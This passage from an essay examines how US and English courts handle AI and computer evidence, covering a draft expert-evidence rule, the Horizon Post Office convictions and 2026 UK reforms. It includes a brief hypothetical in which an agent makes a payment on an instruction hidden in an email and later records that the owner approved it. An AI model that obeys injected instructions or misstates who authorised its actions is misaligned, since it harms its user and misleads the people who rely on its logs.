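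Some commenters think there is no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee seems right to worry about this gap, but a rule that takes more than three years could easily be outdated by the time it arrives.

The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. Under the committee's note, courts would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find the system unreliable, unless an expert can show through validation studies that it makes few errors.

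The draft would probably not cover a gateway entry showing that an agent sent a payment at 10:02, because the entry is not an expert opinion. It probably would cover an AI model's conclusion, drawn from thousands of transcripts, that one agent had led the others. Given the mistakes that METR found in its AI analysts' work, a party offering such a conclusion should expect to need a human who has checked the passages it relies on. Resampling would also need an expert, who could at least give the number of runs and the margin of error.

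A transcript of an agent's stated reasoning can prove that the model wrote "the owner approved this", but it is poor proof that the owner approved anything or that the supposed approval caused the action. The committee thinks the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements, probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. If so, a court would need another way to deal with the weakness of this evidence.

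The committee has also drafted a rule for evidence that someone claims is a deepfake, but is holding it back for now. If one party produced enough evidence of fabrication, the other would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule might help against a forged log, but it would do little about a false entry that an agent really wrote, because that entry would be authentic.

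### The presumption about computers in England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before 2000, a party had to prove that a computer was working properly before using a document the computer had produced. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the presumption replaced it.

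The Post Office scandal began with an accounting system called Horizon, introduced in 1999, which reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office used its figures to prosecute the people who ran those branches. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable, so defendants had to produce evidence that it was not, but the records they needed belonged to the Post Office and its supplier. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

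The presumption still stands, although Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it in March 2026 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Under her amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the government offered to deal with the problem through procedural rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the Horizon defendants, accepted this but called it an "absurdity" that the presumption would remain. He also cited a letter from the minister listing countries with stricter rules, including Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols.

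The procedural rules have changed slowly. At its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on computer evidence so that ministers could consult members of the House of Lords. It also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, did not amend the existing part on hearsay.

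Nearly every prosecution now involves a phone record or a bank statement, so the committee reasonably worries that proving each time that the computers worked could overwhelm the courts. But the presumption suits agents poorly, because an agent can do harm while every computer involved works as designed. The gateway may correctly record that an agent made a payment on behalf of an employee called Keller. That doesn't show that Keller asked for the payment, since the agent may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an email.

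If prosecutors charged Keller with theft, the presumption would support the entry's time and amount. It should not extend to the claim that Keller gave the order, although a jury might not see the difference. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may also help. When a machine's statement depends on information from a person, it requires the party relying on the statement to prove that the information was accurate. It is unclear how courts would apply this rule to an agent that mixes its user's requests with text from strangers.

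Keller's best evidence would be the full transcript, including the email, a copy of the permissions in force that day, and a record from a separate approval system showing no request. An unbroken chain of hashes would not help either side much, because neither claims that anyone altered the entry. Keller's employer would probably hold all of these records. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked during the March debate how a person in this position could make their case without proper access to the system. A right to challenge computer evidence will do little for such defendants unless they can also get the logs.
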